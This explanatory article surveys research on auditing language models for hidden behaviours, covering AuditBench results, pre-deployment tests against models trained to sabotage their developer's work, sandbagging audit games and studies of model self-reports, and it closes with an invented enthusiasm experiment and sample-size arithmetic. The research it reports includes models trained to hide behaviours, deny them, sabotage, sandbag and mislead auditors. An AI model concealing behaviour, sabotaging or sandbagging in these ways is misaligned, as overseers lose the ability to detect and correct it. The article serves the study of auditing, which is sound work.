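AuditBench lets researchers compare auditing methods across 14 hidden behaviours. Several affect the facts a model gives: some models agree with users who are wrong, invent citations about AI safety, or withhold information from users who might harm animals. The researchers used different training methods to give each behaviour to four versions of the same model, and trained every version not to reveal it.

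The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows its results on the Llama versions of the models, with ordinary chat and with one added tool.

| Tools | Share of attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that generates many varied prompts (best version) | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus reports from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
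| Chat, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

These rates are generous because the agent made ten guesses and was counted as successful if any was right. Some tools also hindered the agent. Steering towards honesty often made a model report faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Across all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in only 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and was then trained more strongly not to confess. On that group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Developers often use example conversations to teach real style rules too, although they have less reason to train a model to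 deny them.

Ordinary chat was enough to find behaviours that appear in most replies, such as flattery. However, when some models became steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, the agent mistook this for sycophancy, even though the testing program's reports described it directly.

Newer methods train models to report what they have learned. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on for this purpose and claims it outperforms every other method on AuditBench. *WaXup* (2026) tests a related approach on the benchmark's 56 Qwen versions, asking each model 50 questions about itself.

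An audit can also go wrong by accusing a harmless model or by overlooking rare behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested two harmless models and three that they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. A human working with an automated agent judged all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur, because clear evidence against the other two got lost among thousands of conversations. Similarly, an average error rate could hide the effect of a rule that rarely applies.

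The saboteurs in that test had not been trained to conceal what they were doing. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), one team built models to mislead the auditors. The auditors judged only one of five models correctly at first, and two of five once they could train the models.

### Asking the model about its rules

Asking a model what rules it follows is easy, but may not reveal a rule in its weights. The model may be able to quote its system prompt, because that text is part of the conversation. It has no such text to consult for a rule in its weights, so it may instead give a plausible description of how AI assistants behave.

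Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how accurate these descriptions are. They measured the behaviour of nine models on nine evaluations, running three of the models both with and without extended reasoning. To test sycophancy, for example, they measured how often a model abandoned a right answer under pressure in each academic subject. They then asked the model to predict these rates for itself and for "capable AI agents in general".

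The table shows the average correlation between the predictions and the model's real behaviour.

| What the model saw before predicting | Question about itself | Question about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Asking a model about itself gave no better predictions of its behaviour than asking it about AI agents in general. Averaging the measured behaviour of the other models gave much better predictions, at 0.53, without asking the model anything. For harmful behaviours, models also predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro described themselves no more accurately than smaller models did.

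The models in this experiment had to give rates rather than rules, so the results don't show that models can never describe a rule correctly. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites several studies in which models described a policy they had learned only from examples. AuditBench's models also often confessed to their hidden behaviours before they were trained not to.

Refusals seem to be easier for models to predict. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then made the same requests in new conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 95.7% of the time, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. On requests that a model refused in some wordings but not others, accuracy fell to between 56% and 79%. Many of the requests were plainly safe or plainly harmful, so another model might have predicted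 the refusals just as well. Gondil doesn't report a comparison with another model's predictions, and that comparison undermined the self-reports in Blandfort and Pawar's experiment.

A model can answer a question about itself correctly without having examined itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that says it is a transformer, the usual design for language models, because it was trained to say so.

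Training can also stop a model from explaining its behaviour honestly. Before its final training stage, the rebuilt version of Anthropic's model answered that it gave probabilities as both percentages and odds because of biases in reward models. Afterwards, it answered that it found the format helpful.

Asking a model directly about a particular answer can also give misleading results. When Casademunt and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking whether its last reply contained inaccurate or biased statements, it answered yes more often after truthful replies than after untruthful ones. The models judged the same replies much more accurately when the researchers presented them as another model's work. A model's account of its rules is therefore useful mainly for suggesting what to test.

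### A test of one style rule

Suppose a company tells its raters to favour enthusiastic replies, and an outsider wants to know whether enthusiasm makes a model less accurate. With an open model and a few thousand example conversations, the outsider could adapt the design that would settle the dispute over warm models, training separate copies of the model on plain, enthusiastic and formal versions of the same replies. The original model and the trained copies then answer the same new questions. Graders shouldn't know which model wrote each answer, and should count errors, refusals and abstentions separately.

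The table gives invented results for 1,000 questions with short answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 850 | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Plain | 840 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Enthusiastic | 835 | 150 | 5 | 10 |
| Formal | 835 | 105 | 10 | 50 |

The plain copy made 10 more errors than the original, which is the effect of the extra training. The enthusiastic copy made 50 more than the plain copy, which is the effect of the rule. The formal copy made only 5 more than the plain copy, so a distinctive style doesn't by itself explain the enthusiastic copy's extra errors. Ibrahim and colleagues used cold replies for a similar purpose, but without a plain version.

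The enthusiastic copy of the model gave only 5 fewer right answers than the plain copy, but it abstained 40 fewer times and refused 5 fewer times. This suggests that it mostly guessed where the plain copy had declined to answer. A test that recorded only accuracy, without counting abstentions and refusals separately, would have missed most of the effect.

The experiment measures the effect of teaching enthusiasm through examples. Rewarding enthusiasm in reinforcement learning might have a different effect. If the company's model is closed, the outsider can still add and remove a system prompt instruction to be enthusiastic, but this measures the effect of the instruction, not of the company's training.

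### How many questions the test needs

In the invented results, the error rate rose from 10% in the plain copy to 15% in the enthusiastic one. To detect a rise of this size reliably, researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% level. They then have an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the true rates are equal. If each model answers its own random sample of questions, the number needed per model is

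n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)²

n = 7.84 × 0.2175 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 680

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the rise to be detected.

Asking both models the same questions usually takes fewer, because a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. The comparison, known as McNemar's test, then depends only on the questions that one model gets wrong and the other doesn't. Let u be the share that only the enthusiastic model gets wrong and v the share that only the plain model gets wrong. The number needed is approximately

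n = 7.84 × (u + v − 0.05²) ÷ 0.05²

Suppose both models get the same 7% of questions wrong. Then u is 8% and v is 3%, and the formula gives about 340 questions, half as many as before. If the models' errors were unrelated, they would get the same question wrong only 1.5% of the time. Then u would be 13.5% and v 8.5%, and the formula would again give about 680.

Detecting smaller effects takes far more questions. A rise from 10% to 12.5% would take about 2,500 per model with independent samples. A researcher who suspects that a rule matters only when the user is sad needs enough questions from sad users, since other questions would dilute the effect. These sample sizes account only for chance variation in which questions the researcher picks. More questions can't show whether another training run would have given the same result, so the researcher must also repeat the training.
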